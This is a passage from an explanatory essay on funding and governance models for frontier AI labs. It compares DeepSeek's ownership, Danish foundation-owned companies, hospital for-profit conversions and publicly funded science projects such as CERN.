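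That round reduced Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). If his votes match his stake, he is just above the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires for changing a company's charter. DeepSeek plans to list its shares in 2027, which could take him below that threshold. Its managers have told investors that research will come before short-term sales, but no trust or nonprofit can hold Liang to that if he changes his mind.

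All three labs found investors who accepted little or no control. None of them has raised money on today's scale while capping investors' returns. The largest capped investment in OpenAI was Microsoft's $13 billion.

### Breweries, drug makers and hospitals

Danish companies made a similar trade. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker's shares but has about 77% of the votes. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital. The foundation then lowered the minimum to a quarter but still required itself to hold most of the votes. A year later, Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part in the takeover of Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival. The foundation still controls Carlsberg.

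In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied just over 100 Danish companies owned by foundations, using figures for 2003–2008. They scored how separate each foundation's board was from its company's, partly by whether the same people sat on both. Companies with more separation did better financially. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on such research to suggest that separation helps keep the profit motive from taking over a company's management. It adds that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners, and suggests that Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to, since they serve one-year terms. OpenAI's two boards had very little separation because their members were nearly the same.

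Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not whether companies kept to their missions. Founders also usually handed their companies to a foundation once the business was making money and could grow largely from its own earnings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside money long before they had earnings. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over the company in October 2025, after a slump in the company's shares. The chair and six other directors left after a dispute with the foundation over how fast to renew the board. This is good evidence that a foundation can replace a board and keep the company running, which OpenAI's nonprofit could not do in 2023, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a foundation told a company to give up profits.

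Hospitals show what can happen when investors take over a nonprofit's business. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 points at the others. They found no difference between the groups in how death rates changed, and the new owners did not turn away poor patients.

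*Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), by Picone, Chou and Sloan, reports more worrying results from older conversions. The researchers expected for-profit owners to cut the kinds of quality that patients can't easily see. They found that death rates rose in the first year or two after a conversion, while staffing fell and profits jumped. The harm was much smaller after that.

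Safety testing at an AI lab is even harder for outsiders to see than the quality of a hospital's care, so the older study's warning may apply to labs too. But the studies can't settle the question for them. Researchers can compare average death rates across hundreds of hospitals, whereas people who worry about AGI mostly fear a disaster that has never happened. Hospitals also don't have to outspend one another every year to stay in business.

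A nonprofit's conversion to a for-profit company can pay the public well and still end the original mission. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, converted in 1996, regulators made sure that two new charitable foundations received about $3 billion. The foundations could make grants for health care but did not run the insurer. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left its nonprofit in a similar position, able to fund charitable work but not to run the company.

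### Doing without investors

A group of countries could fund a frontier lab together, as countries already do with CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN costs its members roughly $1.5 billion a year. Matching the compute that Anthropic put into research, training and internal use in early 2026 would cost about eight times as much. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared its plans to CERN. The fund is less than half of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026, and the data centres would serve many users.

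Rich countries could pay much more if they chose to. A public lab would not have to promise anyone a profit, and it could publish its results so other labs would not need to repeat its experiments. But it would have to compete with everyone else for scarce chips, or persuade governments to reserve some for it.

A government-funded lab would still depend on its funders. In 1993, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Lawmakers who vote on a budget every year can demand changes just as investors can before a funding round, though they are likely to ask for local jobs or military uses instead of profits.

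A government could run the project instead, but the researchers might then have no say over its purpose. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left when he learned the Germans had given up, but the project carried on. After Germany surrendered, dozens of the scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but the government used it anyway.

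A rich parent company or founder can act faster than a government, but the lab then depends on one funder. Google paid DeepMind's bills for years and in 2021 ended talks about giving it more independence. Musk stopped donating to OpenAI during the dispute over who would control it. Liang avoided that problem because he both funded and ran his lab. Very few researchers are rich enough to do the same, and he too eventually turned to investors.

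A lab that covers its costs from sales doesn't need a patron or another funding round. Anthropic has come close to covering its costs this way, but only after raising more than $140 billion from investors.
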